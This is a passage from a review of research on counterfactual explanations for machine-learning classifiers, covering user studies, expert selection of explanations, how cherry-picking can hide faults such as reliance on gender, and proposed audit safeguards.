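3. It tries changing one feature at a time, beginning in the middle of the range. If that flips the prediction and the result is not an outlier in the data, it tries a smaller change. Otherwise it tries a larger one.
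4. It also tries changing two or three features together, preferring features that carry information about one another. After changing one, it uses models trained on the data to predict suitable values for the others.

Suppose an applicant says her income could rise by up to $10,000. The program first tries a rise of $5,000. If that gets her the loan, the program next tries about $2,500, and if not, about $7,500. The "feedback" is therefore a set of limits that the user gives in advance. The user does not choose among candidates, but can change the limits and search again if she dislikes the result.

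The 2025 study tested the method in a game. Players fed an alien called a Shub leaves from five plants, three of which affected its health, and had a limited budget for finding the leaves. They set a range for each plant, and when their choice failed, a Help button offered a counterfactual diet. The volunteers were 101 students with no basic knowledge of AI, and the researchers analysed data from 70 of them. Twenty got suggestions from UFCE, 26 got suggestions from DiCE, and a control group of 24 had neither explanations nor a Help button.

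Both groups that received explanations scored higher than the control group during the game and were better at identifying the relevant plants afterward. The UFCE group also outscored the DiCE group (p = 0.022), but the two groups were about equally good at identifying the relevant plants.

Players in both explanation groups set ranges, so this study did not compare counterfactuals with and without user feedback, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it as evidence that those with feedback perform better. The control group saw no counterfactuals, and that difference in information is enough to explain the gap between it and the other two groups. Unequal information can't easily explain the gap between the UFCE and DiCE groups, and feedback can't explain it either, because both groups gave it. The suggestions probably differed in quality, since DiCE players more often changed the two plants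 that had no effect.

The game score also does not directly measure understanding, since a player could raise it by copying a suggestion without learning why the diet worked. The question about relevant plants is closer to the test in the slider experiment, and the choice of method made no detectable difference on that question.

The evidence on satisfaction and trust is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Suffian and colleagues compared UFCE and DiCE on 16 survey questions and found significant differences on four. UFCE players found the suggestions easier to learn from, used them more, had more confidence in them and felt safer relying on them. None of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 tests. Satisfaction with the suggestions did not differ significantly (3.78 against 3.41 out of 5), and trust in the system's predictions was about the same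 in all three groups.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Counterfactuals helped people who would otherwise have had no explanation, but neither study shows that people learn more because they control how the counterfactuals are made. To test that, the game would need a group that receives UFCE suggestions based on someone else's limits.

### One counterfactual or several

When an expert picks a single counterfactual, the user doesn't see the others. Bove's doctoral thesis on explanation interfaces, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), suggests that this could make the explanation harder to understand.

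The thesis reports an experiment with 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. Each read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer whose loan application the classifier had rejected, and saw one of three interfaces. The first showed a single counterfactual, and the second showed 23 from DiCE, each changing at most two features. The third showed the same 23 with tools for comparing them. It highlighted the changes, let people sort and filter them, and displayed a domain expert's rating of how feasible each change was.

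| Interface | Understanding (out of 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 4.16 | 2.1 |
| 23 counterfactuals | 5.14 | 2.5 |
| 23 with comparison tools | 5.00 | 2.9 |

Both interfaces with 23 counterfactuals produced significantly better understanding than the one with a single counterfactual (p = 0.003 without the tools and 0.01 with them). Satisfaction was significantly higher only with the tools, and it was still below the middle of the scale. Bove found no significant difference in understanding or satisfaction between the two 23-counterfactual interfaces.

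This experiment also gave some participants more information than others, but all seven questions concerned information that everyone had seen, so the additional counterfactuals did not simply supply missing answers. The additional examples may have helped participants understand what a counterfactual is. Participants judged, for example, whether a loan ten months shorter would have changed the prediction. They did not have to predict the classifier's answer for a new applicant, so the gain might not extend to that task.

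An expert could keep this benefit by labelling the candidates instead of discarding them. In the interface with comparison tools, the expert rated changes by feature and direction, for example rating it easy to lower a bank balance and difficult to raise it. A reader could then see which advice was realistic and still compare all 23 candidates. The experiment can't show how much the ratings helped, because the same interface also included the other tools.

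### Why the closest counterfactual can teach more

Choosing counterfactuals for plausibility may also make them less useful to learners. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* tested this in the Alien Zoo, the game on which the Shub game above was based. The player looks after a pack of ten aliens, which grows or shrinks depending on the mix of leaves the player chooses. The game lasts 12 rounds, and after every second round the player sees their last two choices beside counterfactuals that would have produced a larger pack.

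A model that predicted how fast the pack would grow replaced the classifier. In its training data, growth increased with plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Half the players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other half saw computationally plausible ones, which in this study meant diets that appeared in the training data. The researchers removed some of the data so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ.

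The researchers recruited 100 people online and, after removing careless or inattentive players, analysed 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group did better, with significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach players what good diets looked like. The evidence is modest, since the difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.11). The closest group was also no better at explaining the rule. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, both groups classified about three correctly, and they found the feedback about equally helpful.

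One likely reason is that novices, who can't tell which diets are typical, judge plausibility by similarity. The researchers also suggest that a near miss may motivate players, while a counterfactual with larger changes may be harder to take in.

Small changes can also make it easier to see what caused the improvement. Suppose a player feeds the aliens three leaves of plant 2 and nothing else. The closest counterfactual might add only one leaf of plant 4, which shows the player what was missing. If that diet isn't in the training data, the plausible counterfactual might add plants 1 and 3 as well. The player would then have to work out which of the three additions mattered.

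An expert's choice could have the same drawback if the expert prefers realistic cases with several linked changes. The extra changes may be worthwhile for a patient who wants advice. If the user is trying to learn how the classifier works, a program could let the expert reject unacceptable candidates and then show the closest remaining one.

### Letting people select the evidence

The best evidence that human selection improves decisions comes from *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studied highlighted words instead of counterfactuals. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that highlighted the ten words that most influenced its prediction. Many were words such as "this" and "movie".

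Participants marked the relevant words in ten sample reviews. A small model learned from these marks to predict which words each person would consider relevant in other reviews, and the program greyed out the rest. Participants then judged 20 new reviews. The classifier was normally right 85 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This let them measure over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted.

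In the first study, of 118 people, some participants wrote down relevant words and others judged the words the classifier had highlighted. A control group saw all the highlights. Selection had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance. People who selected words rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding.

People who judged the words highlighted by the classifier marked an average of 52 as relevant, while those who wrote their own gave only 11, most of them positive. This supports showing an expert a set of candidates instead of asking them to come up with their own.

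In the second study, the program used the majority judgements of the earlier participants who had judged highlighted words, so the 161 new participants did not have to do the selecting. The table below shows the results when each new participant saw a random selection of reviews. Its last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | All highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
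| Accepted the classifier's wrong predictions | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Accepted the classifier's right predictions | 93.6% | 95.1% |

People became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They were not simply more sceptical, since they accepted right predictions at least as often as before. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes. If people accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy with a classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time would rise from about 88 to 91 per cent.

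The improvement also depended on which reviews participants judged. In the second study, selection did not help participants who judged the same 20 reviews as in the first. Lai and colleagues consider the randomly chosen reviews a better test because they had found that mistakes on the original 20 were concentrated in two reviews.

With the panel's selections, participants still felt they understood the AI better, but they no longer rated it more useful, and their workload did not increase. The researchers therefore attribute the higher usefulness ratings in the first study to participants being able to give their own input. This explanation is reasonable but not certain, because it rests on a comparison between two separate studies, and the people who gave input had also practised on ten reviews. Still, it suggests that a specialist's enthusiasm for choosing among counterfactuals would be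 poor evidence that the choice improves anyone's decisions.

### How far the results apply to specialists

The slider experiment and the alien games deliberately removed the knowledge that expert selection depends on, so students had no professional opinion about, for example, feature C. Kölmel and colleagues point out that people may need hypotheses to use the controls productively. A cardiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on fat under the skin has a hypothesis to test, and might learn from controls that taught the students nothing.

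Prior knowledge can also make understanding harder to measure. If a classifier behaves as a cardiologist expects, the cardiologist may predict its answers correctly without learning anything from the explanations. A test for specialists therefore needs cases in which the classifier departs from medical knowledge. It should also check whether specialists look for such departures, since the graduate students who tested Polyjuice's rewrites mostly changed words they already knew were important.

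The extra effort is more likely to carry over to specialists. They may need less time to judge each change, but they still have to learn the controls and keep track of what each setting did. The added work also matters more in a busy clinic than in a half-hour experiment.

The Alien Zoo result is the least safe to apply to specialists because it concerns novices. A physician already knows which measurements change together, so they may find a realistic case with several linked changes easier to interpret than a minimal one that no patient would present. Nobody has tested whether the advantage of the closest counterfactual disappears or reverses for specialists.

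The participants in the film-review studies were more like specialists, because fluent English speakers are good judges of whether a review is favourable. In the second of these studies, some people made the selections and others used the result, as happens when an expert chooses an explanation for a patient or a loan applicant. Lai and colleagues propose collecting selections from domain experts as future work. They doubt that the reduction in over-reliance would occur if the people selecting knew little about the task.

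## When the expert's choice misrepresents the classifier

The knowledge that qualifies an expert to choose among changes can also lead the expert to throw out the evidence of a bad classifier. The argument has four steps:

1. The selected counterfactual is still valid.
2. Readers take it as representative of the classifier.
3. Selection removes changes that conflict with domain knowledge.
4. Some of the removed changes would have revealed a fault.

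If all four are true, readers can form too good an opinion of the classifier even though every explanation they saw was accurate.

### How well each step holds

The first step is safe as long as the program tests the finished counterfactual on the classifier, because the expert can then choose which flips to show but can't invent one. The same test makes the distortion hard to notice, since no single explanation contains an error.

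The second step is about readers, and the best evidence on it is indirect. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how well generalisations from a few explanations of a sentiment classifier hold. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP weight of 0.48. A reader might conclude that words more positive than "memorable" always have at least that weight, but only 3.1 per cent of them did. For the rule to be right 90 per cent of the time, it had to allow any weight from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be of much use to the reader.

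Zhou and colleagues then derived rules automatically from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With 10 explanations, only one kind of rule was right more than 80 per cent of the time, and it concerned common words such as "the" and "of". Rules that started from a belief about how the classifier ought to work did badly. Explanations picked for variety generally led to less accurate rules than explanations picked at random, because they contained too few common words. An expert's picks may have both problems, since they start from beliefs about the field and are not a random sample.

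However, these tests used formulas in place of human readers, and the explanations were weights, not counterfactuals. No one has tested whether people who read expert-selected counterfactuals overgeneralise in this way. Readers might not overgeneralise if they know that the explanation is one of many and why the expert picked it.

The third step depends on the expert's instructions. In the risk-score example, the physician rejected a change of age and so removed the only sign that the classifier used age. The panel that studied eye photographs could only label changes, not reject them, so the suspicious change in eyeliner stayed in the results.

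For the fourth step, Zhou and colleagues describe two imaginary classifiers. The first was trained on text without typos and often misclassifies text that contains them. A counterfactual with random typos would show this weakness, but a careful editor would reject it as implausible. The second classifier labels a text positive if it has at least ten words. Any valid counterfactual for a three-word text must add at least seven words, so an expert who insists on small edits will never find one. Counterfactuals with more than ten words would also help, since they show that the rule is "at least ten" rather than "exactly ten".

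Their real sentiment classifier had a similar quirk. Over a third of common words had weights outside a narrow band around zero, though such words should hardly affect sentiment. This was partly because the classifier gave more negative predictions when deleting these words made a sentence ungrammatical. An expert on film reviews would probably have dismissed the deletion of "the" as irrelevant.

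Not every rejected change reveals a fault, though. A medical risk score should depend on age, so a rejected change to age isn't evidence of a fault. A counterfactual with a negative heart rate shows how the classifier treats impossible records, which hardly matters if the hospital's software blocks them. Filtering can also help people judge individual predictions, as when Lai and colleagues' selected highlights reduced over-reliance. The fourth step is therefore true of only some rejected changes, and the rejection alone doesn't show which ones.

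### Why advice should still leave out impossible changes

Someone refused a loan needs changes she can make. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, add that applicants who make these changes should end up with profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans.

Bad advice can harm other people too. In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) reports simulations in which people made the smallest changes that would flip a prediction. Classifiers retrained on the resulting data tended to perform worse. A bank that gave such advice could expect more credit risk, because applicants would only just cross the decision boundary without coming to resemble reliable borrowers.

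These are good reasons to reject changes when the purpose is recourse, but they don't remove the distortion. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model rejects. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. Bob did not tell her that she would also have been accepted if she had been a man.

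The advice to wait two years was sound, and advising Alice to change her gender would have been useless. But she might have preferred to challenge the decision, and she couldn't consider that because the explanation was designed only to tell her what to do next.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have shown Alice the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues base their definition of cherry-picking on this kind of mismatch. A provider's procedure includes a set of models F, a set of explanation methods M, and a *utility function* u, which scores each explanation for a given case x. The models and methods determine the *admissible explanation space*, which contains every explanation that the procedure could return:

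E(x) = { m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M }

If a method uses random numbers, each random seed (the number that starts the sequence) counts as a separate method. The utility function ranks the explanations in E(x), with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, meaning that the provider showed it even though the procedure's own criterion ranks another one higher.

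In the worked example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Five valid counterfactuals are available.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
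| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the criterion is the fewest changes, counterfactual 1 is the best and showing any other is cherry-picking. But a provider who wants to hide gender can show counterfactual 3 and then say that the criterion was distance, with income and age scaled to run from 0 to 1. Under that criterion, counterfactual 3 is the best by a small margin. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the provider leaves out part of the real procedure. It is hard to object to, since both criteria are standard and reasonable.

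### Why auditors often miss it

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access for an outside auditor. With full access, the provider shares the code, models, seeds and criterion. With partial access, some of this is missing, such as the seeds or the model. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as might happen if rejected applicants or journalists pooled them. Even full access covers only the procedure that the provider says it used.

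The test of full access used census income data, a random forest and the random-search version of DiCE. Running DiCE with ten seeds gave up to ten counterfactuals for each person. The hypothetical provider secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claimed to choose by distance, the auditor could detect the lie, because some of the chosen counterfactuals were not the closest available.

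When the expert claimed to choose by the number of changes, the explanations for the first ten people showed no discrepancy. Several counterfactuals often changed the same number of features, so he could usually find an innocent-looking one that was just as good. Among the first 100 people, eight had an explanation worse than the best available. An auditor who drew ten of the 100 at random would miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time. Drawing 30 would reduce that to about 5 per cent, so a larger audit would help a lot in this case.

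For partial access, Hinns and colleagues tested whether cherry-picked explanations score worse on the usual quality measures. They used the random version of DiCE, which replaces one feature with a value from another record, then tries two, and so on, and returns the first counterfactual it finds. They ran it with 50 seeds for the classifier and 50 for the search, each time with and without a ban on changing the sensitive features, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with the ban changed *fewer* features on average, since a smaller search space can make it easier to find a sparse solution by chance.

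In the other 75 pairs, the ban brought no such improvement, so its effect does tend to be detectable. But an auditor usually sees one run and has no matching run to compare it with. Changing the seed also altered distance and a statistical measure of plausibility about as much as the ban did, and sometimes more. Switching to a different version of DiCE made a larger difference than changing the seed.

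If there are no limits on the models or methods, someone who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking even in principle, because any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method. In practice, computers store numbers with limited precision, so the possibilities are finite, but there are far too many to check. Finding one better counterfactual would prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out would require checking every alternative.

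A provider who claims to use a simple model is easier to catch. Suppose the provider's explanations are that women should raise their income above €50,000 and men should lower theirs below it. A linear model that adds up income and gender treats a rise in income the same way for everybody, so it can't have produced these explanations. The provider must have misdescribed either the model or how the explanations were made.

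These experiments used one dataset, one type of classifier and one family of explanation methods. They also tested whether an auditor can detect *selection*, which is harder than detecting the fault it hides. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on gender, and can query it, can change gender in every record and count how many predictions change, without using the explanations. Counterfactual explanations are most valuable for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, which are also the faults that selection can hide most easily.

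### An honest preference can have the same effect

Whether a choice counts as cherry-picking does not depend on the expert's motive. A provider might show counterfactual 3 because counterfactual 1, which changes the applicant's gender, would cause a scandal, while a debt adviser might show it because no client can act on a change of gender. Both leave the applicant with the same impression, and if the published criterion is the fewest changes, both have cherry-picked.

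But if the published procedure is for an expert to pick the most realistic option, it is unclear whether either has done so. The utility function is then the expert's own judgement, so whatever the expert picks ranks first. Hinns and colleagues also assume that a procedure gives the same result every time on the same case. An expert might choose differently next week, so an auditor can't rerun the procedure to check it.

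This definition of cherry-picking, by design, does not cover whether a stated procedure is fair. A provider that openly excludes gender from all its explanations is therefore not cherry-picking, but anyone who misses that disclosure will still be misled.

An honest expert may hide more than a dishonest provider. The provider only has to intervene when an explanation would be embarrassing, and each intervention carries some risk of discovery. An expert who thinks gender is irrelevant as advice will reject it in every case. Unlike the provider, though, the honest expert has no reason to object to publishing the rejected options.

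### The step at which the label should change

An expert may also disagree with the classifier about when a counterfactual is finished. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *V-CECE*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, compared the two on photographs taken from cars. Each photograph shows a situation in which the car has to stop, and the aim is to edit it until the classifier's label changes from "Stop" to "Move". The method works as follows:

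1. A program compares the objects in the photograph with those in the most similar photograph of the other class. It finds the cheapest set of additions, removals and replacements that would turn one list of objects into the other. The cost of each edit comes from distances between concepts in WordNet, a database of word meanings.
2. A vision-language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looks at the current picture and picks the next edit from the set. In two other versions, the order depends on how often each edit occurs across the whole dataset.
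3. An image generator makes the edit.
4. The classifier labels the new picture. The process stops when the label changes or no edits remain.

Making every edit in the set is guaranteed to change the label for lists of objects, but not for edited pictures. When the program made all the edits to the pictures, the label from DenseNet, a convolutional network, changed in only 85 to 89 per cent of cases.

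In a survey, 31 people looked at the original photographs and the numbered edits. They marked the step at which the label should change and said whether the picture had serious visual faults. The table shows the average number of edits.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier's label changed | Edits until people thought it should | Gap | Pictures without serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet (convolutional) | 5.22 | 2.21 | 3.0 | 60% |
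| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 7.35 | 2.27 | 5.1 | 34% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 5.96 | 2.66 | 3.3 | 30% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 6.31 | 2.25 | 4.1 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.1 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 1.6 | 70% |

In one photograph, a car blocks the road. The first edit removes the car, and both people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the result "Move". DenseNet changes its label only after six edits, by which time the program has also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo in the picture.

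Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models interpret the scenes much as people do and that the other classifiers do not. A large gap shows that removing the object people consider decisive was not enough to change the classifier's label, but it doesn't show what the classifier responds to instead. DenseNet may rely on buildings, or it may have reacted to traces left by the image generator, which accumulate with every edit.

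The design also limits what the gap can show, because each sequence ended when the classifier's label changed. People who thought the label should change later could not mark a later step and could only answer that it should not have changed at all. A classifier that changes its label too early, perhaps because of a trivial edit, would therefore not produce a negative gap. The Claude models had another advantage. Their prompt asked whether the car had to move or stop given its surroundings, which is close to the question people answered, while the other classifiers had only learned from labelled pictures.

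Ordering the edits does not seem to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier. It needed 3.10 edits in its own order, compared with 2.65 in the order based on the whole dataset. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was small. They collected no information about the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants were experienced drivers.

A road-safety expert would accept the removal of the car and expect the label to change. When it doesn't, the expert has to accept further edits, such as removing the pavement, to obtain a valid counterfactual. A reader who sees only the finished picture may still assume that the car made the difference. The most useful fact about DenseNet is that removing the car did *not* change its label, and readers can see this only if the program shows the prediction after every step.

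The expert's choice could also hide a smaller fault in Claude 3 Haiku. The model's label often changed when the program removed vegetation, which has little to do with whether a car must stop. An expert would have good reason to reject that edit as irrelevant.

### The case against plausibility at all costs

One of the propositions attached to Altmeyer's thesis is that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI". The argument concerns methods such as Revise, which use a separate generative model to make counterfactuals realistic. If the classifier has learned its task badly and the reader credits it with that realism, the method has, in Altmeyer's word, "whitewashed" an untrustworthy model.

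The faithfulness measure of Altmeyer and colleagues can test the claim. To generate each sample from the classifier, they start from random values and repeatedly adjust them so that the raw output for the target class rises, adding a little noise each time:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ | y⁺) + ε rⱼ

Here E, the energy, is the negative of the raw output for the target class y⁺, ε is the step size and rⱼ is random noise. After many steps, x is a sample of the inputs the classifier associates with that class. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of these samples. *Implausibility*, a measure based on data density, is the average distance from the counterfactual to real training cases of the target class.

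They also built ECCCo, a method that looks for faithful counterfactuals by adding two penalties to the 2017 formula, one for high energy and one for uncertain predictions. The table shows results on Californian housing data for two classifiers, each an ensemble of several networks. The first had ordinary training, while the second also learned to generate realistic cases. Lower is better in both results columns.

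| Classifier | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 2017 method | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| | Revise | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Ensemble that also learned to generate cases | 2017 method | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| | Revise | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

With Revise, the two classifiers look equally good, with implausibility scores of 0.58 and 0.59. With ECCCo, the ordinary ensemble scores 1.94 and the second classifier 0.69, which shows that the ensemble has learned the data much less well. For the second classifier, plausibility and faithfulness hardly conflict, and Revise does about as well as ECCCo on both.

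An expert who picks the most realistic option could have the same effect as Revise, because the realism would come from the expert's knowledge. The comparison also suggests that if an expert has to discard most of a faithful method's proposals, the classifier may have learned something wrong. With an ordinary search, the cause is less clear because the search may produce odd proposals even when the classifier is good.

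The faithfulness measure needs the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees, and its results depend on the choice of distance. ECCCo leads on this measure partly because it minimises the same energy that generates the samples. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the measure barely separated the methods, with all their unfaithfulness scores between 0.243 and 0.248.

More importantly for expert selection, the measure scores one counterfactual at a time, so five counterfactuals could each lie close to the classifier's samples while all leaving out gender. Measuring the distortion that selection causes would require comparing the whole set an expert accepts with everything the classifier responds to.

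Altmeyer prefers to change the classifier so that its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. Counterfactual training, a method developed by Altmeyer and colleagues, generates counterfactuals while the classifier is learning. It compares the finished ones with real cases of the target class and penalises the classifier for the difference. It uses the unfinished ones as adversarial examples, which the classifier must learn to label correctly. Designers can also mark features such as age as immutable, which makes the classifier less sensitive to them.

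This method reduced implausibility by up to 90 per cent. When some features could not change, it also reduced the size of the changes needed by 19 per cent on average. An expert would have fewer proposals to reject, and for a better reason. But the method requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that a classifier has already made.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to publish a log of the rejected candidates with the classifier's prediction for each. In the loan example, an auditor would see that three of the five valid counterfactuals changed the applicant's gender. But the log contains only what the program proposed. If someone locks gender before the search begins, as is common practice for recourse, the program never proposes changing it, so the log can't show that changing it would affect the prediction. A dishonest provider can also run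 the search several times and publish the most favorable log.

The log is more useful if it records why the expert rejected each change. "Nobody could make this change" concerns feasibility, and "no such case exists" concerns plausibility. "This should not affect the decision" points to a possible fault in the classifier and should be reported to whoever maintains it. An expert could reject a change of gender for the first reason or the last, and a busy expert may tick whichever comes first. Nobody can verify that the stated reason was the real one.

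A provider could also show the automatic result beside the expert's choice, so that readers can see what the expert changed. But the automatic result depends on the method, the seed and the criterion. If the criterion in the loan example were distance, the program would pick counterfactual 3, as a tactful expert would, and readers would see no difference. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the seeds in advance or combining results from several. They also want providers to state the search budget as a number of evaluations, because a time limit allows more evaluations on a faster computer. In fields such as banking, they would like regulators to agree on shared standards for the whole procedure. Even then, an auditor who reproduces a published run can't know how many other runs the provider left out.

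Using several experts guards against one person's quirks but not against beliefs they all share. A majority vote among ophthalmologists would probably drop eyeliner from the list more reliably than a single expert. It would be safer to keep any candidate that at least one person wants to keep, and to include people from outside the field, as the eye-photograph panel did. That would cost more and leave readers with a longer list.

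Deciding what an explanation is for before the expert chooses among the changes would prevent much of the confusion. The expert should reject impossible changes if the explanation is for recourse, but keep implausible ones and label them if it is for an audit. However, one person may need both kinds of explanation, as Alice did, and a provider could call every explanation "advice" to justify leaving out the awkward ones.

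A provider could therefore add a simple test to any advice. For each feature the expert or the rules excluded, the program would change only that feature in every record and report how often the prediction flipped. The test needs no search and no judgement about plausibility, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. The sparsest counterfactual for the woman in the loan example both changed her gender and raised her income by €3,000, so changing gender alone might not have flipped her prediction.
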